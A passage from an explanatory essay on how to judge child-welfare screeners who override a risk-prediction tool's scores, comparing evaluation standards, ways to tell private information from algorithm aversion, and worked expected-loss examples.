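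Vardi and Sedoc tried the tests on 100 pairs of options covering 22 topics. People judging independently tended to agree more with one another on recommendations that passed more of the tests. The link was statistically significant for six of the seven models. But people can agree and be wrong, and a model that recommended investigating every family would pass all four tests. Passing the tests is therefore only weak evidence that a recommendation is right, though failing them is a good reason to distrust it.

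### Explaining one override

The four standards give different verdicts on the worker who investigated the family with a score of 6% and found no harm.

| Standard | What a reviewer needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Match the outcome | Whether the child was being harmed | Wrong |
| Minimise expected loss | The risk, the strength of the caller's description and the cost of each mistake | Right, if a missed case is more than about five times as bad as a needless investigation |
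| Judge the reasoning | The worker's reasons and the model's data | Right, if the worker relied on relevant information that the model lacked |
| Judge the procedure | The record of workers and scores over many cases | None on this decision alone |

A reviewer may know only that the score was low and that the worker investigated, not why. The worker may have disliked taking advice from an algorithm, misread the screen, or thought the tool predicted the wrong thing. The caller may have provided information that the model lacked. The worker may also have accepted the risk estimate but weighed the consequences differently.

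A worker may care about different consequences than the county does. *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, a UConn Today report on research into child-welfare decisions, describes the burden of an unnecessary investigation as largely invisible and borne mostly by the family. A worker who expects a public outcry over a missed case, but not over a needless investigation, may investigate at a lower level of risk than the family would think fair.

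A county could separate these explanations by asking workers for two estimates before they decide. Suppose its tool, like Allegheny's, predicts removal from home and puts the chance at 6%. The worker estimates both the chance of removal and the chance that the child is in danger.

| Explanation | Worker's estimates | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different costs | About 6% for both | The worker investigates other families at similar risk, with or without a score |
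| Dispute over the target | About 6% for removal, but higher for danger | Overrides cluster where removal and danger come apart, as with truant teenagers |
| Private information | Higher for both | Colleagues who hear the same call also raise their estimates |
| Aversion to algorithms | Higher for both, with no new facts | The worker accepts the same figure when it comes from a colleague |
| Plain error | Inconsistent | The worker withdraws the override after a second look |

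The estimates are not conclusive, because workers may choose numbers that justify what they already want to do, and several explanations can be true at once. Explaining a worker's decision also doesn't show whether it was appropriate. Private information can be too weak to justify an override, and a worker who dislikes algorithms may happen to reject a bad score.

### Under-reliance or skilled judgment

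Suppose an experienced screener routinely discounts low scores when a caller sounds credible. In a typical experiment, the screener would see the same written facts as the model, and the researchers would score each decision against a recorded outcome. Discounting the scores would lower the screener's accuracy, and the researchers would report under-reliance. An ethnographer observing the screener at work would hear the calls and see how the screener compared them with the family's history, and might describe the same habit as skilled judgment.

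The experimenters and the ethnographer could both be reporting accurately what they saw. The experimenters, like most of the researchers whose studies Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, removed the private information that might make the habit sensible. The ethnographer saw that information but did not see whether it led to better decisions.

Which side is right depends on how informative the calls are. If credible callers have a likelihood ratio of 3, overriding 100 scores of 6% leads to a loss of 84, compared with 144 for following them. If the callers' accounts add nothing to the score, the risk stays at 6%, and the same 100 overrides lead to a loss of 94, compared with 54 for following the scores. The screener could make the same decisions and sincerely give the same reasons in both situations, so no one could tell from the overrides or the explanations which situation the county was in.
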